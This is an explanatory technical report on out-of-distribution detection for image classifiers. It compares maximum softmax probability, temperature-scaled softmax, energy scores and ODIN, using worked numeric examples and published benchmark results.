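# Softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, and whether learning theory supports them

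## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does a score do in it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that a classifier cannot sensibly classify because they come from a different source than its training data. The problem arises wherever nobody fully controls what a classifier will receive. A food classifier will eventually be given a selfie, and a self-driving car will meet a scene that its training didn't cover. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give both examples in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and say the car should alert a human and hand over control.

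A classifier for K classes assigns every input to one of the K, even an input that belongs to none of them. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A network trained to sort these photographs will also assign one of the ten classes to a picture of a house number from SVHN, a collection of street-view digits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports that a WideResNet, a common design for image recognition, gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, so those probabilities alone barely distinguished the two images.

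### Logits, softmax and training

For an input x, the last layer of the network outputs K real numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), one per class. These are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, and the largest one determines the predicted class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises from 2 to 5, the first class's probability rises to 0.98.

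Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, raising its logit from 2 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.02. Training therefore pushes up the correct logit relative to the others on the training examples. The loss has no term for inputs outside the K classes, so it doesn't force the class probabilities to be nearly equal for such inputs.

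Networks often assign high softmax probabilities to inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the top class got an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But a randomly chosen real digit got a higher top-class probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, so the probabilities still helped separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even though they were misleading as measures of confidence.

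### What the detector will face

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, P_ID. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from some other distribution, P_OOD. How much P_OOD must differ from P_ID is partly a matter of convention. A blurry photograph of a dog is unusual for a classifier trained on sharp ones, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts it as ID because "dog" is still the right answer. Most researchers in the field try to detect inputs from new classes. Yang and colleagues allow a stricter definition for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject anything that departs from its training data.

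Once someone deploys the classifier, ID and OOD inputs arrive mixed together. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the test stream as

P_test = (1 − π) P_ID + π P_OOD

where π is the share of OOD inputs. Nobody knows π in advance. It could be one in ten thousand or one in two, and it could change from week to week.

Nobody knows P_OOD either, and the training set normally contains no OOD examples, which sets the problem apart from ordinary classification. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) compares this to a two-class learning problem with every training example of one class removed. One could collect some OOD examples and train on them, though Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that there are infinitely many kinds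 to collect. Some methods do train on collected examples, under the name "outlier exposure". According to Yang and colleagues, these generally detect much better, though their performance depends heavily on how closely the collected outliers match the ones that turn up later.

### Scores, rankings and thresholds

A score is a function S that assigns a single number to each input. A post-hoc score can be computed from a trained network without retraining it, so it is easy to add to an existing system and leaves the network's class predictions unchanged. The three scores in this report use only the logits. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the K class probabilities, the temperature-scaled version divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and the energy score combines all K logits into one number through the sum of their exponentials.

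To get a detector, one adds a threshold λ: the input counts as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and as OOD otherwise.

A score only ranks inputs from less to more familiar, and the threshold λ turns that ranking into decisions. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and if λ doubles too, the decisions also stay the same. A bad threshold can lead to poor decisions even when the ranking is good. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, and the standard measures of performance either fix it by a rule or avoid using one.

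Suppose a detector gives these scores to six ID and four OOD inputs:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.0, 5.2, 3.5 |
| OOD | 6.8, 5.2, 4.1, 2.0 |

With ID as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. At λ = 5.2, it accepts five of the six ID inputs and two of the four OOD inputs, so the TPR is 83% and the FPR is 50%. At λ = 7, it accepts none of the OOD inputs but only half of the ID inputs, so the FPR falls to 0% and the TPR to 50%.

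FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower values are better. Accepting at least 95% of the six ID inputs means accepting all six, so λ has to drop to 3.5. Three of the four OOD inputs score at least 3.5, so FPR95 is 75%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as λ decreases. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. The toy list has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The top three ID inputs each score above all four OOD inputs, which accounts for 12 pairs. The ID input at 6.0 scores above three OOD inputs, the one at 5.2 scores above two and ties with one, and the one at 3.5 scores above one. The total is 18.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 77%. Random guessing would get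 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, because they set the threshold. If the ID input at 3.5 had scored 5.5 instead, FPR95 would have dropped from 75% to 50%, while AUROC would have risen from 77% to 85%. On real data, one score sometimes has the better FPR95 and another the better AUROC. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against SVHN, the energy score had the better FPR95 (35.59%, against 48.49% for MSP) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96%, against 91.89%).

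Neither measure depends on π, since each compares the ID scores with the OOD scores regardless of how many inputs of each kind there are. This is convenient for researchers, who don't know π, but π affects what share of the inputs a user's detector accepts are OOD. At λ = 3.5, the toy detector accepts every ID input and 75% of OOD inputs. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, it accepts 15 of those along with the 980 ID inputs, so only 1.5% of the accepted inputs are OOD. If 500 are OOD, the figure is 43%.

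### Which way is up?

From here on, a higher score means a more ID-like input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) use the same convention. In physics and in the original definition, energy is lower for familiar inputs, so Liu and colleagues negate it.

Many papers use the opposite convention, in which a larger score means more OOD. Zhang and colleagues define the score as a measure of "OOD-ness" and flag an input when its score is above the threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, also flip their scores to follow this convention. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists MSP with a minus sign.

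Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive class and negating all the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. (Forgetting the minus sign would turn the toy detector's 77% into 23%.) FPR95 can change, though. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 read literally is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects while catching 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list, catching all four OOD inputs means rejecting everything with a score up to 6.8, which includes three of the six ID inputs. The same detector then has an FPR95 of 50% instead of 75%.

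Papers don't always make clear which version they report. The first release of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treated ID as positive, and release 1.5 treats OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but still measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of *ID* data are correctly classified.

### Far and near OOD

How hard detection is depends a great deal on what P_OOD contains. Far OOD data differ clearly from the ID data, while near OOD data resemble them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues put SVHN, MNIST, a set of textures and a set of scenes in the far group. Their near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other kinds of objects. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same groups.

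Shin and Kim suggest that near OOD is harder because a near-OOD input activates the network's features for its predicted class much as a real member of that class would, whereas a far-OOD input largely does not. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, MSP with a standard ResNet-50 reaches an AUROC of 85.23% on far OOD and 76.02% on near OOD.

In some cases, ID and OOD images are so alike that it makes no sense to ask a detector to separate them. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" includes many vans, as does the CIFAR-100 class "bus" to some extent. If one dataset is ID and the other OOD, a detector has to accept one van and reject another that looks just like it, using only the images and not the labels that distinguish them.

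The line between near and far OOD is also blurry. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how hard existing detectors found them, so near OOD is expected to be harder there. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, however, they found that MSP did slightly better on near OOD (80.27%) than on far OOD (77.76%). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distances between datasets using the image-and-text model CLIP, and puts SVHN at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 instead of a far one.

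### Unfamiliar inputs and plain mistakes

A classifier can also be wrong about a familiar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such errors as a separate problem from OOD detection, although they used MSP for both. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A meerkat (near OOD) and a house number (far OOD) should both set off an OOD detector. A bear that the classifier labels "ape" should not, because it is ID, and a detector scores better on the usual tests if it lets the bear through. Jaeger and colleagues think this is the wrong test for most purposes, since people usually want to catch wrong answers, whatever the cause.

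A low MSP may mean that the input is OOD, or just that it is a hard example of a known class. Krumpl and colleagues tested MSP on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained. It separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but for misclassified ID images the figure fell to 67.70%. GRAM, a score based on statistics from the network's inner layers, reached almost 90% for both groups, but it was no better than chance at telling correct classifications from mistakes, a task on which MSP reached 84.75%.

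Li and colleagues therefore propose two scores with two thresholds, one for deciding whether the input is ID and the other for deciding whether to trust the predicted label. In their experiments, adding a dedicated OOD score to MSP helped noticeably when the OOD data were far from the ID data, but only marginally when they were near.

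## How are the three scores computed, and when do they disagree?

All three scores reduce the same K logits to one number, but their formulas differ enough that they can rank the same three inputs in three different orders.

### The formulas

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability in 2016, as a simple baseline for later detectors to beat:

MSP(x) = max_i exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

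Write f_max(x) for the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(f_max(x)) gives

MSP(x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(−(f_max(x) − f_j(x)))

This form shows that MSP depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. For an input A with logits (8, 2, 2), both gaps are 6, exp(−6) is about 0.0025, and the MSP is 1 / (1 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.995. MSP is lowest when all K logits are equal, where it is 1/K, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as the gaps grow. With ten classes, it lies between 0.1 and 1.

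In 2017, Liang and colleagues added a temperature T, a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

S_T(x) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

At T = 1 this score is the same as MSP. Liang and colleagues train the network at T = 1 and change T only when they compute the score. Dividing by T shrinks every gap by the same factor. At T = 2, A's gaps fall from 6 to 3 and its score falls from 0.995 to 0.909. At T = 1000, the highest value they tried, the gaps are 0.006 and the score is 0.33467, barely above one third. The range is still 1/K to 1, but at high temperatures the scores cluster just above 1/K, so a detector has to keep several decimal places to tell them apart. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

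Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, combines temperature scaling with a change to the input. Before scoring an image, ODIN changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score. They found that this can raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. This step needs gradients from the whole network as well as its logits. The temperature-scaled softmax score omits this step, so ODIN's published results don't measure the effect of temperature alone.

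Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score for OOD detection in 2020. With the sign that makes higher values more ID-like, it is

Energy_T(x) = T log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

For A at T = 1, the three exponentials add up to about 2,996, and the logarithm of that is 8.005. The energy score gets its name from physics: Liu and colleagues treat −f_j(x) as the energy of pairing input x with class j, and the formula for Helmholtz free energy combines the K energies into −Energy_T(x). In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already interpreted logits this way, as a measure of how probable an input is. But they also changed how the network was trained, whereas Liu and colleagues can compute their score from an ordinary classifier.

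Unlike the softmax scores, the energy score has no fixed range and can be any real number. It does stay close to the largest logit. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the bounds:

f_max(x) ≤ Energy_T(x) ≤ f_max(x) + T log K

At T = 1, the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most 1.1 with three classes, 2.3 with ten and 6.9 with a thousand.

The minus sign in the original definition is easy to get wrong. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the free energy with its minus sign but states that OOD inputs usually get lower values than ID inputs. Liu and colleagues found the reverse. A detector that followed the textbook's description would tend to accept OOD inputs and reject ID inputs.

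### Adding a constant to every logit

Let B be an input with logits (4, −4, −4), and let C be an input whose logits are each 4 higher, (8, 0, 0). In both cases the largest logit exceeds the other two by 8, so B and C have the same MSP, 0.9993, and the same softmax score at every other temperature. Their energy scores at T = 1 are 4.001 and 8.001, which differ by exactly 4.

This holds for any constant c, because

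exp((f_i(x) + c)/T) = exp(c/T) · exp(f_i(x)/T)

In the softmax, the factor exp(c/T) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the energy score, it comes out of the sum and adds T log exp(c/T) = c to the score.

Software relies on this property to avoid numbers that are too large to store. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, point out that in 16-bit half precision, exponentials overflow once a logit exceeds about 11. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating. The softmax then needs no correction, but the energy score needs the largest logit added back. Half precision also rounds every MSP above roughly 0.9998 to exactly 1, because the closest number below 1 that it can represent is about 0.9995. The most confident predictions therefore can't be ranked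 against each other.

The energy scores' ranking can change only if c varies from one input to the next, because a constant c shifts every score by the same amount. Ordinary training doesn't prevent c from varying, since the cross-entropy loss depends only on the class probabilities, which c doesn't affect. Grathwohl and colleagues call this an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". Two networks could therefore give identical class probabilities for every input, and so have the same loss and the same MSPs, but rank inputs differently by energy.

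An extreme case can arise by accident if somebody stores the logarithms of the class probabilities instead of the logits. This amounts to subtracting the energy score at T = 1 from every logit. The softmax scores do not change, but the energy score at T = 1 becomes log 1 = 0 for every input, and its original value cannot be recovered from the stored numbers.

The softmax discards the common level of the logits, meaning any constant added to all of them, but it still depends on their scale. Doubling A's logits to (16, 4, 4) doubles the gaps between them and raises its MSP from 0.995 to 0.99999. Papers often explain the difference between the scores a little loosely, by saying that the softmax discards the size of the logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant diseases, describes it as normalising away their absolute magnitude, and Wang, Li and colleagues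 (2022) write in *ViM* that it discards their norm.

Adding a constant to the logit of only one class changes the gaps between logits, so it can change all three scores. *TriScore* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the energy score, because some classes get larger logits on ID data in general, even when the evidence in a particular image is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

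### An identity that links the scores

Taking the logarithm of MSP turns the fraction into a difference:

log MSP(x) = f_max(x) − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) = f_max(x) − Energy_1(x)

For A, the left side is log 0.995 = −0.005 and the right side is 8 − 8.005 = −0.005. For any other temperature, the logarithm of the softmax score is f_max(x)/T − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T), and multiplying by T gives

T log S_T(x) = f_max(x) − Energy_T(x)

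with the same T on both sides. As Wang and colleagues note, a strictly increasing function of a score leaves its evaluation unchanged. Ranking inputs by MSP is therefore the same as ranking them by the largest logit minus the energy score.

So if two inputs have the same MSP, their energy scores differ by exactly as much as their largest logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with logits of about (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50). Both have an MSP of 0.70, but their energy scores differ by 0.42, as do their largest logits. They describe the second prediction as much more confident. However, its logits are close to the first prediction's with 0.4 added to each, so this is true only if adding the same amount to every logit counts as greater confidence.

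If two inputs have the same largest logit, MSP and the energy score at T = 1 rank them in opposite orders, unless they tie on both. For example, the logits (5, 0, 0) give a higher MSP than (5, 4, −9), 0.987 against 0.731, but a lower energy score, 5.013 against 5.313. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that increasing any logit other than the largest raises the energy score and lowers MSP. When an input strongly resembles two classes, this ambiguity therefore lowers its MSP but raises its energy score.

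Liu and colleagues use the identity to argue that MSP is a biased score and unsuitable for OOD detection. Both the largest logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument for classifiers that sort users' requests to a dialogue system.

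The identity alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because subtraction can remove noise as well as signal. If the common level of the logits varied between inputs for reasons unrelated to whether they were ID, that variation would affect the energy score but not MSP. Whether subtraction removes more signal or more noise depends on the network and the data.

### Three inputs in three orders

Now compare A and B with a third input, D, whose logits are (5, 4, −9).

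| Input | Logits | Gaps below the largest | MSP | Softmax score at T = 1000 | Energy score at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2, 2) | 6 and 6 | 0.995 | 0.33467 | 8.005 |
| B | (4, −4, −4) | 8 and 8 | 0.999 | 0.33511 | 4.001 |
| D | (5, 4, −9) | 1 and 14 | 0.731 | 0.33500 | 5.313 |

From most to least ID-like, MSP gives the order B, A, D. The softmax score at T = 1000 gives B, D, A, and the energy score gives A, D, B.

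MSP depends mostly on the smallest gap. For D, the gap of 1 adds exp(−1) = 0.37 to the sum in the denominator, while the gap of 14 adds less than a millionth. D's MSP would still be 0.731 if its third logit were −90. B ranks above A because its gaps are 8 instead of 6, but both scores are close to 1 and differ by only 0.004.

Dividing the gaps by T = 1000 makes them tiny, and exp(−g) is almost exactly 1 − g when g is tiny. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the sum of the gaps, which is 16 for B, 15 for D and 12 for A. D's gap of 14 now counts in full and makes up for its gap of 1, so D moves ahead of A.

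The energy score depends mostly on the largest logit, which is 8 for A, 5 for D and 4 for B. The other logits add 0.005 for A, 0.313 for D and 0.001 for B. B ranks first under both softmax scores because its largest logit is far above its other logits, but last under the energy score because all its logits are low.

With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it at every temperature, so changing the temperature never changes how inputs are ranked. MSP and the temperature-scaled score can therefore disagree only when there are at least three classes. The energy score can disagree with both even with two classes.

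Two other common scores behave much like the energy score or MSP. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, f_max(x), as an alternative to MSP. It ranks the inputs A, D, B, as the energy score does. The entropy of the softmax, −Σ_i p_i(x) log p_i(x), is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Ranking from low to high entropy gives B, A, D, the same order as MSP.

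*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. By the identity, the two differ by −log MSP at T = 1, which is close to zero when the prediction is confident. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) favours entropy because it uses all the network's outputs, not just one. But Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related measure, the divergence of the softmax from a uniform distribution, and found that its results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

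We can't tell from the logits which inputs are ID, so none of the three orders is right in itself. D could be an ID image that is hard to assign to one of two similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this often happens with ImageNet, where many classes look alike, so the probability spreads over several of them and MSP wrongly marks the image as OOD. D could also be an OOD object that shares features with two known classes, and then the detector should give it a low score.

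Experiments suggest that the answer varies between networks. Shijo and colleagues compared three networks with ImageNet as the ID data and reported these FPR95 values:

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

The score in the first column treats high values among the logits other than the largest as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. The score in the middle column ignores those logits, and the score in the last column treats high values among them as evidence that the input is in-distribution. ResNet-50d does best with the first score, Swin Transformer with the middle one, and MobileNetV3 with the last.

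### A photograph and a house number

The best-known illustration of the difference between MSP and energy is Liu and colleagues' comparison of the CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, their largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would have separated the images just as clearly. The MSPs are nearly equal because each image's top logit is far above the other nine, and the softmax does not depend on the logits' overall level.

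The pair illustrates that two inputs can have nearly equal MSPs but quite different energy scores. It doesn't show that energy is the better detector. Both scores rank the photograph above the house number, and the differences of 4.08 in energy and 0.01 in MSP can't be compared directly because the scores use different scales. A difference matters only relative to how much that score varies among other ID and OOD inputs. For example, replacing MSP with −log(1 − MSP) would spread out the values near 1 without changing the ranking.

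It is also easy to construct a pair that shows the opposite. Logits of (8, 2, 2) and (7.3, 7.3, −9) give nearly equal energy scores, 8.005 and 7.993, but their MSPs are 0.995 and 0.500. Wu and colleagues present a text example that is similar to Liu and colleagues' example and has the same limitation. In it, a known and an unknown request both have softmax scores above 0.85.

Results on the full datasets are more informative. For this network on SVHN, energy had the better FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC. Average logits give some idea of where the differences come from. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues report that the largest logit averages 9.02 on CIFAR-10 images and 5.51 on SVHN images, while the other nine logits average −0.12 and 0.84. The mean of all ten logits is therefore about 0.79 for CIFAR-10 and 1.31 for SVHN. If we take the mean as the common level,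 which the softmax discards, that level was on average slightly higher for the OOD images. The largest logit was higher for CIFAR-10 because it was further above the rest, and the softmax scores use that gap too. At least for this network, an advantage of energy over MSP would probably have more to do with how the two scores depend on the gaps between logits than with the common level.

The other logits can also make the energy score much worse at detecting OOD images. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested CLIP as a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The logits other than the largest were again higher on average for OOD images, for instance 17.89 on iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs) against 17.32 on ImageNet. Because the sum includes 999 of these logits, they can add a good deal to the energy score. Averaged over three sets of far-OOD images, FPR95 was 77.39% for energy, 64.86%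 for the maximum logit and 43.67% for a softmax score.

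## What does changing the temperature do?

The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits count towards a score. In published tests, raising it has often helped the softmax score, especially on far OOD data, but has hurt the energy score. The limits of the two formulas at very high and very low T explain the difference.

### Very high and very low temperatures

Write g_j(x) = f_max(x) − f_j(x) for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class j. The temperature-scaled softmax score is then

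S_T(x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(−g_j(x)/T)

When T is much larger than all the gaps, exp(−g_j/T) is close to 1 − g_j/T. The K gaps add up to K times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit f_mean(x), so

S_T(x) ≈ 1 / (K − (K/T)(f_max(x) − f_mean(x)))

At high temperatures, the softmax score therefore ranks inputs by their largest logit minus their mean logit. For the earlier examples A (8, 2, 2), B (4, −4, −4) and D (5, 4, −9), these differences are 4, 5.33 and 5, which gives the order B, D, A.

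At low temperatures, the ranking depends on the smallest gap, which is the one between the top two logits. The top class always adds 1 to the sum, and each other class adds exp(−g_j/T). As T approaches zero, all these other terms shrink, but the term with the smallest gap becomes much larger than the rest. The smallest gap is 6 for A, 8 for B and 1 for D, so the order is B, A, D, the same as for MSP. As T rises, D overtakes A at about T = 13.6.

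Very low temperatures cause rounding problems. At T = 0.1, A's score differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁶, so double-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. It's easier to compute the gap between the top two logits directly.

With two classes there is only one gap, g, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), which rises with g at every T. The two limits therefore rank inputs the same way, and the largest logit minus the mean is g/2.

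The energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most T log K, so it approaches the largest logit as T approaches zero. At high temperatures, exp(f_j/T) is close to 1 + f_j/T, and

Energy_T(x) ≈ T log K + f_mean(x)

The term T log K is the same for every input, so at high temperature the ranking depends on the mean logit. This can change the order even with two classes. At T = 1, the logits (3, −3) have an energy score of 3.00 and the logits (2, 1) have 2.31. At T = 10, the scores are 7.37 and 8.44, and the order reverses because the second input has the higher mean logit.

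At every temperature, the softmax score depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the others. In the energy score, the largest logit has less extra influence as the temperature rises, until it counts no more than any other.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the logits, since multiplying the logits and T by the same number leaves the softmax score unchanged. A network with gaps of around 10 between its logits needs a T well above 10 to get near the upper limit. CLIP compares images with class names by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so T = 1 is fairly high for its unscaled outputs. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) tested temperatures from about 0.001 to 2 in CLIP-based detectors and found that the choice made little difference within a certain range.

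### Why a high temperature can help the softmax score

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of a high temperature by keeping one more term in the approximation. They define two averages over the K − 1 classes other than the top one:

U1(x) = (1/(K−1)) Σ g_j(x)

U2(x) = (1/(K−1)) Σ g_j(x)²

U1 is the mean gap to the top logit and U2 is the mean squared gap. Up to second order,

S_T(x) ≈ 1 / (K − (K−1) U1(x)/T + (K−1) U2(x)/(2T²))

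so the score ranks inputs by U1 − U2/(2T). A large mean gap raises the score and a large mean squared gap lowers it.

Liang and colleagues found that on their DenseNet, another common image-recognition network, U1 tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, which helps detection. But among images with the same U1, ID images tend to have a larger U2. U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, so the gaps for these ID images tend to vary more. They suggest this is because some classes look alike and others don't. For example, a photograph of a dog gets a fairly high logit for "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". In their example of an OOD image, one logit was large and the others were all close together.

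At moderate temperatures, the U2 term subtracts more for the ID image than for an OOD image with the same mean gap. Input D has the pattern of the dog photograph, with one class close behind the top class and another far behind. D has U1 = 7.5 and U2 = 98.5, while A has U1 = 6 and U2 = 36. At T = 10, U1 − U2/(2T) is 2.6 for D and 4.2 for A. At T = 1000, it is 7.45 for D and 5.98 for A, because the U2 term is almost zero.

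Once that term is negligible, raising T further has almost no effect. Liang and colleagues prove that, without any change to the input, the detection error approaches that of a detector that ranks inputs by U1 as T goes to infinity. In their experiments, the gains levelled off above roughly T = 100. Using the largest logit minus the mean logit as the score gives the same ranking as an infinitely high T, without needing a temperature.

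The approximation is only valid when T is large compared with the gaps, so it can't by itself explain the improvement over MSP. For A at T = 1, it gives 0.037 instead of the true 0.995. But even without the approximation, uneven gaps lower the softmax score at every finite temperature. This is because exp(−g/T) is convex in g, so for a given mean gap the score is highest when all the gaps are equal. The ranking stops depending on how uneven the gaps are only in the high-temperature limit.

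Whether raising T helps has to be tested by experiment. If a network gave OOD images more uneven gaps than in-distribution images, the same penalty would help MSP detect them, and raising T would remove that penalty.

### ODIN step by step

For each image x, ODIN works as follows:

1. Run x through the network and compute log S_T(x), usually with T = 1000.
2. Use backpropagation to find out how log S_T(x) would change with each pixel value, and move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it.
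3. Run the changed image x̃ through the network and compute S_T(x̃).
4. Accept the image as ID if S_T(x̃) is above the threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The formula for the second step is

x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇_x log S_T(x))

Here ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the step raises the score. Liang and colleagues adapted the step from adversarial examples, where a similar one lowers the score of the correct class to make the network misclassify the image. ODIN doesn't require the correct class. If it accepts an image, the network still labels the unchanged version.

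At high temperatures, the gradient of log S_T(x) is close to 1/T times the gradient of f_max(x) − f_mean(x). The step therefore increases the difference that the score then measures.

To first order, the change raises log S_T(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same softmax score, so the ID images' scores rise more. If ε is too large, the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

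### How much of ODIN's gain comes from temperature?

Liang and colleagues trained DenseNets and Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their OOD data were Tiny ImageNet, the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN, and random noise. They either shrank the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images to 32 × 32 pixels or cut random patches of that size from them. For each OOD set, they chose T from ten values between 1 and 1000 and ε from 21 values between 0 and 0.004.

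ODIN's best-known result is for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on patches from Tiny ImageNet. Compared with MSP, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. With a Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Their ablations show that temperature and the input change each help when used alone, and that the combination is generally better than either. Another of their experiments allows a rough split. They chose the settings on one OOD set and then tested the detector on the others. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, patches from LSUN led to T = 1000 with no input change, while the other sets led to T = 1000 with ε = 0.0014. Assuming the same settings applied in this experiment, the FPR95 values were:

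| OOD set | MSP | T = 1000 only | T = 1000 and input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, patches | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, patches | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature accounts for most of the improvement in every row, including 28.1 of the 30.4 percentage points for the patches from Tiny ImageNet. The input change improves results further on four of the five sets and worsens the result on the other. Salehi and colleagues also conclude that temperature generally improves the separation more than the input change does.

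On other data, the best settings vary more. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tested ODIN with several ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of images from other classes that ImageNet classifiers often fail to reject. A ResNeXt at T = 1000 with no input change had the lowest FPR95, though 76.93% is still poor. A ResNet-152 at T = 100 with an input change of ε = 0.0024 had the highest AUROC, 82.18%.

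### Choosing the settings without seeing the test data

ODIN's headline results depend on tuning with examples of the OOD data that the detector will face, which a user normally lacks. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, chose the T and ε that gave the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the rest.

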